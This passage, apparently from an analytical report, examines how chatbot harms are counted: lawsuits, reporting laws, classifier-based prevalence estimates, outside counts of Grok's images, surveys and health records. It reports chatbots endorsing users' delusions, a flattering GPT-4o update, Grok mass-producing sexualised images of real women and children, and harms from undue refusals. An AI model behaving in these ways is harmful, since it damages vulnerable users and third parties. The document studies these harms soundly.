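The number of cases has more than doubled in ten months, but harm may not have grown as fast. Bereaved families today have read about other families and can find lawyers who know the subject. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law had helped file a dozen complaints in California before it added four more in October.

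States have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. A state can bring such a case without waiting for a victim to come forward, and the states also cite milder harms that no individual would sue over, such as poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. However, the eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so together they are little more evidence than a single complaint would be.

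No verdict has settled whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, and KQED described the families on 1 December as still finding out. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. A settlement compensates a family, but it usually comes before a court has decided what caused the death. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein pointed out in 1984 that the disputes that reach trial are an unrepresentative sample, because the parties tend to settle the clear ones. The share of trials OpenAI wins would therefore be a poor guide to how many of the claims against it had merit.

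### Who must report what

Laws that oblige companies to report could capture cases in which no one sues. Four such duties exist or will soon take effect.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and some deployers | Serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
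| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches, loss of control | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few frontier developers | Much the same as in California | January 2027 |

The dates in the second row are new because an EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties mostly concern systems used for purposes such as hiring or credit, so an ordinary chatbot would come under the first row. The framework paper identified no other jurisdiction that had a duty to report AI incidents in May 2026. In June, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that could lead to federal reporting.

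The EU counts an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A suicide linked to a chatbot could qualify. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The deaths behind the San Francisco lawsuits all fall far below that threshold.

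Many chatbot harms also fall below the European threshold. The woman in Lisbon has lost her friends, but she has no harm to her health that a doctor could certify. Someone who leaves a decent husband because a chatbot called him a narcissist, or who loses a month's wages to bad tax advice, would fall below it too. In principle, the European wording could also cover a refusal that led indirectly to a death, but the provider would have to learn that the user had died and connect the death to the refusal.

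That difficulty affects every reporting duty, since a company can report only what it knows. A user who dies after a conversation looks to the provider like one who has stopped logging in. A legal duty mainly improves one of the six filters, disclosure. If each filter again lets through 40 per cent of cases, a duty that every company obeyed fully would raise the share of harms on record from about 0.4 to about 1 per cent. Outsiders might not see even those cases, because none of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports.

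California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. This will be the first regular public count of its kind, but it will leave out users whose distress the system missed. A low number could therefore mean that few users were in danger or that the chatbot failed to recognise most of those who were. A high number could include many mistaken referrals, such as when ChatGPT offered crisis resources to testers who had asked about ADHD.

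### How well drug-safety reporting works

Drug regulators have collected reports of side effects since the 1960s. Manufacturers must usually pass on the serious cases they hear about, while in many countries doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports with reactions found by other means. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

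If people reported chatbot harms at that rate, the five reports in the invented example would represent about 83 people harmed (5 ÷ 0.06), with a range from 28 to 250. The true number is probably higher, because drug harms are easier to identify and report. A drug has a name, a dose and a prescription, and a doctor who knows its side effects may see the patient again. A chatbot user has no prescriber, may never mention the chatbot to a doctor, and may have talked to a model that the company has since replaced. The harms alleged against chatbots, such as delusions, dependence and suicide, are also common among people who have never used one, which makes it hard to attribute any single case to a chatbot.

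Regulators avoid part of the problem by comparing proportions instead of totals. Suppose a regulator collected reports about chatbots, and 20 of the 200 about chatbot A concerned delusions, compared with 40 of the 2,000 about all the others. Delusions would make up 10 per cent of A's reports and 2 per cent of the rest, a ratio of five to one. If A's users reported every kind of problem twice as readily, both of A's numbers would double and the ratio would stay the same. The method fails when publicity links one harm to one product. After a famous lawsuit about ChatGPT and delusions, people who had noticed nothing odd about their relative's chats would look again, and reports of delusions involving ChatGPT would rise even if delusions had not become more common.

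Side-effect reports record what happened to people who took a drug. Like lawsuits, they miss patients who fell ill because a useful drug was unavailable, since nobody files a report for them. A chatbot regulator that copied this reporting system would learn about harm from permissive outputs but very little about harm from refusals.

In another respect, chatbots should be easier to monitor than drugs. A chatbot company often has the full, timestamped text of a conversation and can search it for signs of harm that nobody has reported, whereas a drug company can't directly observe its products' effects and has to wait for someone to report them.

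## Counting at-risk users and harmful outputs in usage data

A company that wants to count people who never complain usually draws a random sample of its conversations and runs a classifier over them. The classifier, often a language model with written instructions, flags conversations that show signs of a particular danger, and people read some of these to check how often it is right. This gives an estimate of prevalence, the share of people or conversations affected by a condition or harm. A user who has never complained is as likely to be sampled as an equally active user who complains every week.

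### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI published the best-known estimates of this kind in the announcement that also described its clinicians' ratings. They cover ChatGPT users active in a given week. The last column, from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, converts them into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
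|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The percentage of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the percentage of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The rows can't be added together because some users show signs of more than one problem. The total is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. A yearly figure also can't be calculated from a weekly one, because the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal intent might be the same people every week or a largely different group each time.

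These are counts of people at risk, and ChatGPT may have harmed few or many of them. Platformer cites a survey figure that 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. A product with 800 million users would have many suicidal users even if it had never harmed anyone, and talking to it may have helped some of them. The counts also don't show whether guardrails should be tighter or looser. A suicidal user can come to harm because ChatGPT described a method or because it refused to keep talking, and the 1.2 million could include people harmed in each way.

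To estimate how many at-risk users are harmed, an analyst would need to know how often ChatGPT answers them badly. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in conversations about suicide, but, as with the clinicians' ratings, it didn't give the rate itself. The rate could have fallen from 20 to 7 per cent or from 1 to 0.35 per cent. If each of the 1.2 million users got one relevant response a week, 84,000 people would get a poor response at the 7 per cent rate and 4,200 at the 0.35 per cent rate. OpenAI did publish a failure rate of 9 per cent on an automated test of more than 1,000 suicide conversations, but it had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warned that the rate doesn't represent ordinary use.

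Platformer hoped for new figures within six months to a year. More than a year later, OpenAI doesn't appear to have repeated the three estimates. It has released other usage data, including *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which covers how often people use the product and for what. In October 2026 it also released its first report on use by teenagers (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). If OpenAI does repeat the estimates, lower figures needn't mean that fewer people are at risk, because the company expects its definitions and tools to change and has warned that later figures may not be comparable.

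### What classifier errors do to a small percentage

OpenAI cautioned that when a condition is this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. This is because of a classifier's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged).

Suppose that 0.15 per cent of a million users are at risk, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's announcement does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its own classifier.

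| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 999 | 2,349 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 997,501 | 997,651 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in a thousand users who are not at risk, but there are so many such users that they make up 43 per cent of the people it flags. It flags about 0.235 per cent of all users, although only 0.15 per cent are at risk.

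Epidemiologists correct for this with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The flagged share consists of true cases that the classifier caught and non-cases that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

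With the numbers above, this is (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.15 per cent, which is the true prevalence. But the company has to know the specificity very precisely. If it took the specificity to be 99.95 per cent instead of 99.9, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.21 per cent. At 99.8 per cent it would estimate 0.04 per cent, and at 99.7 per cent the formula would give a negative prevalence. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. If the company took it to be 80 per cent instead of 90, it would estimate 0.17 per cent.

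If OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent for psychosis and mania were simply the share flagged by a classifier, false positives alone could account for it. A classifier with a specificity of 99.93 per cent would be expected to flag that share of a population with no cases. This is very unlikely to be what happened, since psychosis is not that rare, and OpenAI may well have corrected its figures for classifier errors. But outsiders can't check the correction without the error rates.

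Measuring specificity directly to within 0.02 percentage points would require people to read roughly 96,000 conversations that contain nothing of interest. Reading a sample of the flagged conversations to find what share are genuine takes much less work. If readers confirmed 57 per cent of 400 flagged cases, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, which would put the prevalence between 0.14 and 0.16 per cent.

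That still assumes the sensitivity is known, and missed cases are hard to find. In the example, 150 of the nearly one million unflagged users are missed cases, so a reviewer would have to check about 6,700 unflagged users, on average, to find each one.

Counting users instead of conversations adds a further distortion. If one flagged conversation puts a user in the count, heavy users are more likely to be counted by mistake. If one conversation in 10,000 is wrongly flagged, someone who has 50 conversations a week has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrongly counted that week, compared with 0.01 per cent for someone who has one.

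### A week of conversations with Claude

Anthropic has published more about its method. Sharma and colleagues studied the rated conversations and a random sample of 1,499,397 others from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

A small model first discarded conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model then graded each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales covered the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The other four covered circumstances that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it and tendency to treat it as an authority. Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that it had happened. Other models grouped and summarised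 the results, so nobody had to read users' conversations.

About 1,140 of the conversations (0.076 per cent) had a severe potential to distort beliefs. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of the first kind and about 300,000 of the second each day.

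The first rate is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent for psychosis and mania, although the figures are close. OpenAI counted users in a week and looked at their state of mind, while Anthropic counted conversations and looked at both what the user wrote and what Claude did. If people had ten conversations a week and each affected conversation involved a different person, 0.076 per cent of conversations would amount to 0.76 per cent of users.

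As with the rated conversations, the overall rate depends on the mix of subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some distortion. The rate was less than 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

Screening first saves money and probably reduces false alarms. A model that wrongly graded one conversation in a thousand as severe would produce about 1,500 false cases in the whole sample, more than the total number of cases Sharma and colleagues found. It would produce only 110 among the conversations that passed the screen. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because the conversations that pass are the ones most easily mistaken for real cases.

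The screen also misses some real cases. Among 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it removed about 12 per cent of those that the larger model would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. Correcting for a loss of that size would raise the 0.076 per cent figure only slightly, to about 0.086 per cent. But the 12 per cent may not apply to ordinary conversations, because about 22 per cent of the rated conversations passed the screen, compared with 7 per cent in ordinary use.

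The check on the larger model was less thorough. One person graded 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 grades. The model gave the same grade 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. But one level can be the difference between moderate and severe, which matters when counting severe cases. Fifty conversations are also too few to establish a very low rate of false alarms, because even with none in the sample, the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent. The 0.076 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues advise against treating such figures as precise.

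The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They regard both figures as probable lower limits, since users who come to regret something may never say so. Those who do may say so in a new chat, and the researchers analysed each chat separately. The model can detect that a user still holds a false belief only if the user says he is convinced or describes acting on it.

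A count is a lower limit only if the cases counted are genuine. Sharma and colleagues tested this last classifier on a handful of examples, arguing that if it were prone to false alarms, it would have produced many spurious hits. That argument rules out a high rate of false alarms but not a low one. They describe 13,172 conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorted action. If the classifier wrongly flagged regret in 1 per cent of these, false alarms would account for about half of the roughly 270 cases it found.

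The screen removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the count excludes most third parties whom users set out to hurt with Claude's help. Sharma and colleagues also did not estimate how often Claude refused requests it should have answered, so the users it wrongly refused are not counted either. The same method would work well for counting them, though people would still have to judge which refusals were undue.

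### Counting Grok's pictures from outside

Outsiders can't sample private conversations with ChatGPT or Claude, but they could count many of Grok's pictures because anyone on the social network X can ask Grok's account to alter a photo, and the account posts the result publicly. Requests to undress women and children surged after 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

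Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used one model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample. Bouchaud analysed images for the research group AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*.

| Count by | Images examined | Period | What they counted | Share |
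|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December – 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December – 8 January | People of any age or sex in sexual positions, underwear, swimwear or the like | 65% |

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes a day-long count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. According to TechSpot, Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85 per cent.

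The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample of 20,000, including 101 that probably showed children. Grok had posted about 4.6 million images in the period, so the CCDH's extrapolation multiplies each count by about 231, giving roughly 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children.

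Sampling error accounts for little of the uncertainty in the larger figure. The 95 per cent margin of error on a share of 65 per cent in a sample of 20,000 is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The figure for children is based on 101 images, so its range is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classifier errors can also distort the figure for children much more than the figure for sexualised images. If the CCDH's tool had a sensitivity and a specificity of 95 per cent, the Rogan–Gladen formula would change the share of sexualised images from 65 to about 67 per cent. But only 101 images, or 0.5 per cent of the sample, were counted as showing children, and a tool that correctly classified 99.5 per cent of the other images would have flagged about 100 of them by mistake. The accuracy of the estimate for children therefore depends on the human checks of the 101 images.

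The definition matters more than either source of error, because an ordinary beach photo could meet the CCDH's definition. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the CCDH didn't look at users' requests, so it couldn't separate altered photos of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. Three million is a count of images, and the number of people harmed must be lower, since some of the people shown were invented, some may have consented and some appeared many times. Even so, no plausible correction would make the problem small, because a very large part of what Grok posted was sexual by each count.

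xAI didn't respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment. Grok's own account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", which Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes, but a chatbot's post is a poor substitute for a company's statement. X, which xAI owns, said that it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity. On 8 or 9 January it limited image-making through the account to paying users, and on 14 January it said that it would stop the account from putting real people into revealing clothes. Neither change covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make such pictures in private. Engadget reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

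### After the restrictions

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, checked Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image by Grok, and looked for cases in which a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had made it. A model flagged 2,643 conversations and a human reader confirmed 1,526 of them (58 per cent), almost the same proportion as in the worked example above.

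That is 3.05 per cent of the conversations they could analyse, or 2.94 per cent without the 57 cases in which users said they wanted a picture of themselves. The restrictions may have helped a great deal, but comparing 3 per cent with January's 41 to 65 per cent can't show this, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and have no data from before the restrictions.

The figure could be too low because X no longer supplied the images for 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or moderators had deleted them, and abusive images are probably more likely than others to disappear. The share would be 3.0 per cent if none of those conversations were abusive and 5.8 per cent if all of them were.

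The model may also have missed a larger share of cases than it did in testing. Fontana and colleagues tested it on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, and it caught about 98 per cent of the true cases, which implies roughly one miss among the 100 unflagged conversations. In the full collection, it left more than 47,000 conversations unflagged. If one in a hundred of these were a missed case, there would be about 470 more cases, and the prevalence would be 4 per cent. But the actual rate could be far lower or several times higher, because one miss is very weak evidence.

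The study's 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases, so action against a few accounts might have prevented a good deal of abuse. The model classed nearly a quarter of the people depicted as private individuals, but it often confused private individuals with people who post for an audience, and it assigned the right public role only 52 per cent of the time.

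Because Grok posted its pictures publicly, some of the people in them found out. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who replied to a picture of herself on 5 January, "Immediately delete this." People in pictures made in the app can't find out this way, and researchers can't count those pictures.

Even public posts are not freely available for research. X refused Fontana and colleagues' request for access under the EU's Digital Services Act, so they collected the data through ten of their own accounts, probably in breach of X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked AlgorithmWatch, the advocacy group where he works, from researching such images.

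### Privacy and control of the data

Better estimates generally require intruding more on users' privacy. To measure a classifier's errors, somebody has to read conversations about suicide, abuse or delusions that users thought were private. To find out whether a user came to harm, a company would have to link that person's chats over months and perhaps contact them. Anthropic limited its study to single conversations to protect privacy, so it can't say what happened to anyone afterwards. OpenAI's announcement reports no follow-up of users either.

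People who know that a company reads their chats may also stop confiding in the chatbot. The number of users who appear to be at risk would then fall without anyone being safer, and the users left out of the count would be those most afraid of being watched.

Reading conversations is also slow. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. Reviewing a random sample takes far fewer people than trying to catch every dangerous conversation, so a company could estimate the size of a problem fairly well without reaching most of the people who have it.

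For now, the companies decide what to count, how to define it and whether to publish the results. Anthropic has released its classification instructions, so a rival could measure the same things, but only the rival could apply them to its own users' conversations. Authorities can sometimes force companies to hand over information. Several American states have subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of users' safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). But a subpoena produces evidence for one investigation, and the public may never see it.

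### Compulsory transparency reports

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed that AI companies publish regular reports like those social media companies publish. For each kind of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm and report how often it occurred. It would also describe its safeguards and how it enforces its rules against misuse, and assess how well both work. They argued that governments should require these reports if companies wouldn't publish them voluntarily. They also noted that the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, had about a dozen transparency measures for general-purpose models, none of which dealt with how people use the models.

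Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object that reporting would be expensive, since it requires experts and coverage of many languages, and that it would damage their reputations and reveal data that competitors might find useful. They answer that companies now leave others to bear the harm, and that more competition would be good for everyone else. They also argue that reporting is feasible because it needs only a small sample, and software can pick out the relevant conversations for people to judge.

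This is true of common harms. If 1 per cent of conversations contained bad legal advice, a sample of 10,000 would include about 100 cases, give or take 20. A harm found in one conversation in a thousand would yield about ten cases, and chance could easily make that four or 17. For anything as rare as the severe distortions in Anthropic's data, the company would need a far larger sample and a classifier to search it, which would raise the problem of specificity again. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that software can't do the whole job. The company could use any classifier that reliably recognised a harm to block the output, so the harms that remain tend to be those that classifiers recognise badly.

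Their proposal covers only harmful outputs, which would reward a company for refusing more, since each refusal means one less output that might be reported as harmful. Companies could avoid this by having the same readers judge a random sample of refusals and publishing the share that were unjustified.

The reports could also put honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that improved its classifier would find more harm and publish a higher number than a rival that made little effort to detect it. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring each company to publish its classifier's sensitivity and specificity, measured on a common set of conversations that independent readers had already judged.

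## Surveys of victims and studies of health records

A company that searches its users' conversations can see what people typed but usually not what happened to them afterward. Researchers can learn more from a victim survey, in which interviewers ask a random sample of a population the same questions and count everyone who describes a harm, including those who told nobody at the time. Researchers can also search the notes that doctors and nurses keep about patients.

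### What a victim survey measures

Criminologists adopted victim surveys because police figures include only the crimes that somebody reports and an officer records. The US National Crime Victimization Survey, which has run since the 1970s, usually finds that the police hear about roughly half of violent crimes or fewer. When police figures rise, the survey helps show whether crime has risen or victims have become more willing to report it.

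A victim survey can estimate both the share of people affected and the reporting rate, which a company can't get from its complaints. Suppose that interviewers question 2,000 chatbot users, 40 describe a harm, and 4 of those had told the company. The share affected is 2 per cent and the reporting rate is 10 per cent. The reporting rate is imprecise because it depends on four people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 24 per cent. Interviewers could also ask the same 2,000 people whether a refusal had ever left them worse off, which would give comparable figures for both kinds of error. If they sampled the whole population instead of users, they would also reach third parties.

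Governments could do some of this cheaply by adding questions to existing surveys. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, already asks children aged 13 to 15 in England and Wales about harmful material online. In the year to February 2026, 12 per cent had seen a lot or a fair amount of content that showed or encouraged self-harm. With one more question, the ONS could find out how often a chatbot had written it.

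### Sexual images made with AI

UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) reports the largest recent survey of children on this subject. UNICEF ran it with Interpol and ECPAT International, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. In 2024 and 2025, interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of nine countries. They asked how often in the past year "someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Any answer except "never" counted as a yes.

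The last column of the table gives the share of cases that the child had told nobody about. It covers seven other kinds of sexual abuse involving technology, such as sharing a child's real pictures without permission.

| | AI-made sexual image in the past year | Other cases told to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 12% |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 43% |
| Brazil | 3.0% | 43% |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 44% |
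| Colombia | 2.2% | 47% |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 49% |
| Montenegro | 0.4% | 59% |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 60% |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 71% |

Few children reported an AI-made image in the countries where children most often kept other abuse to themselves, and the rate was highest where they nearly always told someone. UNICEF warns that differences between countries may partly reflect how willing children are to talk to an interviewer, and this pattern fits that explanation. If it is right, the figures for Pakistan and Armenia are low partly because some children didn't tell interviewers what had happened to them. But the comparison covers only nine countries, Serbia doesn't fit the pattern, and children may talk more freely about abuse where it is common.

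UNICEF estimates that the nine rates amount to 1.1 million children. Its earlier statement, *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), gave at least 1.2 million, but that figure covered 11 countries, so the smaller number does not indicate a decline. Brazil and Pakistan account for 70 per cent of the 1.1 million. Each child interviewed in Pakistan represents more than 20,000 others, so the estimate of 280,000 victims there is based on the answers of about a dozen children. A few children who misunderstood the question or ticked a box as a joke would change the estimate substantially.

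For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child-protection nonprofit Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States, and 6 per cent said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had made deepfake nudes of them. The question had no time limit, so this figure isn't comparable with UNICEF's yearly rates. In a study published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent said it had happened to them. The tools have become much easier to use since then, so that figure is now mainly useful as a baseline.

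All these surveys miss people who don't know that an image of them exists. Thorn also questioned 24 young people who had made such images of others, and about a quarter said they had never shared them. That is only about six people, but the people depicted would probably have answered "no" in good faith. The surveys may also count images that nobody ever made, because UNICEF notes that blackmailers sometimes threaten children without having any compromising material, and a child may believe them. I expect unaware victims to outnumber mistaken ones, though none of the surveys can establish this.

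### Whom victims tell

In the 21 countries where UNICEF asked about the seven other kinds of abuse, children had told nobody about 41 per cent of cases. They had told a friend about 23 per cent, and had reported fewer than 1 per cent to the police, a social worker or a helpline. An official count would have missed more than 99 cases in 100. The most common reason for telling nobody was not knowing where to go or whom to tell (25 per cent), followed by embarrassment (18 per cent). A young woman in the Dominican Republic told an interviewer that she kept quiet because her mother would have taken away her access to Facebook.

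Thorn asked the 82 people in its sample who knew of a fake image what they had done about it. Of these, 34 per cent had told a parent or another trusted relative, and 35 per cent had reported the person responsible through an online tool. Thorn asked the rest of the sample what they would do, and 62 per cent expected to tell a parent or trusted adult. The share who said they would go to the police was 32 percentage points higher than the share of victims who had gone. A company that asked users whether they would report a harm would probably greatly overestimate its reporting rate.

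British helpline figures count only the cases that are reported. According to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery*, Report Remove, a service for children who want sexual pictures of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The yearly rate has roughly doubled, but this may be partly because more children have heard of the service. If British children were affected at the same rate as children in Montenegro, the lowest of UNICEF's nine rates, there would be about 19,000 victims aged 12 to 17 each year, more than 20 times the current yearly rate of reports.

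Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary on an Australian MP's website, describes a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. Of those who had suffered sexual victimisation online, 18.7 per cent had told an AI about it, while 13.2 per cent had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. More than a third had told no human being. AI companies may therefore hold accounts of abuse that no authority has. A guardrail against sexual conversations with minors could also turn away a girl trying to describe what someone did to her, and the refusal might end her attempt to get help.

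### Young people who confide in chatbots

Surveys of chatbot use suggest that such conversations are common. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports a survey of 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17, conducted in November and December 2025. Two thirds had used a chatbot or AI companion, and 31 per cent of those users, or about a fifth of the whole sample, had asked it for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a nationwide survey of almost 11,000 teenagers, 25 per cent of whom had used chatbots for mental-health support. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* puts the available estimates at roughly 25 to 50 per cent, but some of these come from samples that included only chatbot users.

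These figures show how many people could be helped or harmed. Asking users whether the chatbot helped would mostly measure approval, so questions about events would be more useful. An interviewer could ask whether someone had stopped a medicine, ended a friendship or put off seeing a doctor in the past year, and only then ask whether a chatbot had played a part. The interviewer could also ask whether a chatbot had declined to help, and what the person did next.

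Thorn drew its respondents from online panels whose members had signed up to take surveys. Quotas and weights made the sample resemble the country in age, gender, race and region, but weighting can't correct for how members joined. Thorn recruited every child through a parent or caregiver, who had to consent, and acknowledges that children in less supportive or highly restrictive homes may be less likely to take part. Those children may also be the most likely to tell a chatbot about a frightening experience.

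### Accounts from users and from their families

The Human Line Project, a support group, uses a form to collect accounts from people who believe that a chatbot damaged their own or a relative's mental health. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 of these accounts, sent between August 2025 and February 2026. Raters with clinical experience found delusional beliefs in 102 accounts, and in 50 of these the chatbot had apparently endorsed the belief. Other common consequences were isolation (57 per cent of all accounts), the breakdown of a relationship (33 per cent) and job loss (17 per cent).

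Like other collections of complaints, this one can't show how common the harm is. It is useful for comparing 95 accounts that users wrote about themselves with 90 that relatives, partners and others wrote about users. Raters found a loss of insight, meaning the person couldn't recognise the beliefs as symptoms, in 22 per cent of the users' own accounts and 60 per cent of the others. All four suicides were reported in other people's accounts. Surveys that question only users would thus tend to miss the worst cases, and would find more of them by also questioning someone else in the household.

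Relatives also miss some cases. Of the 13 accounts about people under 18, the young people wrote 12 themselves. The two groups of accounts may also describe different kinds of cases, since a family is more likely to seek a support group after a conspicuous breakdown. In the 86 accounts that gave a date, Morrin and colleagues found that the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025. Those months followed the flattering GPT-4o update, but the form also opened around then, and people would have remembered recent events best.

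### Searching the notes of a health service

Health records avoid some of this self-selection because clinicians write notes about every patient, whether or not the patient blames a chatbot. Researchers search the notes for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and then people read each match and judge whether the chatbot seems to have done harm.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the health records of psychiatric services in a Danish region with 1.4 million inhabitants for 22 terms, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

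| | Denmark | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients in mental-health care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Material searched | 10.7 million notes | 578,058 records |
| Patients left after the search and screening | 126 | 73 |
| Patients apparently harmed | 38 | 28 |
| Share of all patients | 0.070% | 0.013% |

Most of the difference between the two shares comes from what the researchers counted. The Danish cases include six of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five of eating disorders, which the American study would have left out. Only 11 were mainly about delusions. That is 0.020 per cent of patients, fairly close to the American figure.

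The Danish team also looked for benefits. It found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks. Similar numbers of patients had apparently been helped and harmed. But neither study had a category for patients harmed by a chatbot's refusal. If a patient asked a chatbot for help, got none and became worse, the notes would probably record only that the patient became worse.

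Bergson and colleagues say their figure of 0.013 per cent agrees with OpenAI's published estimates for psychosis and mania. The match is probably a coincidence, because OpenAI's weekly figures cover possible signs of illness from any cause, while the Vanderbilt study counted patients whose notes, over more than three years, described a chatbot making their psychosis worse.

### What clinicians do not ask

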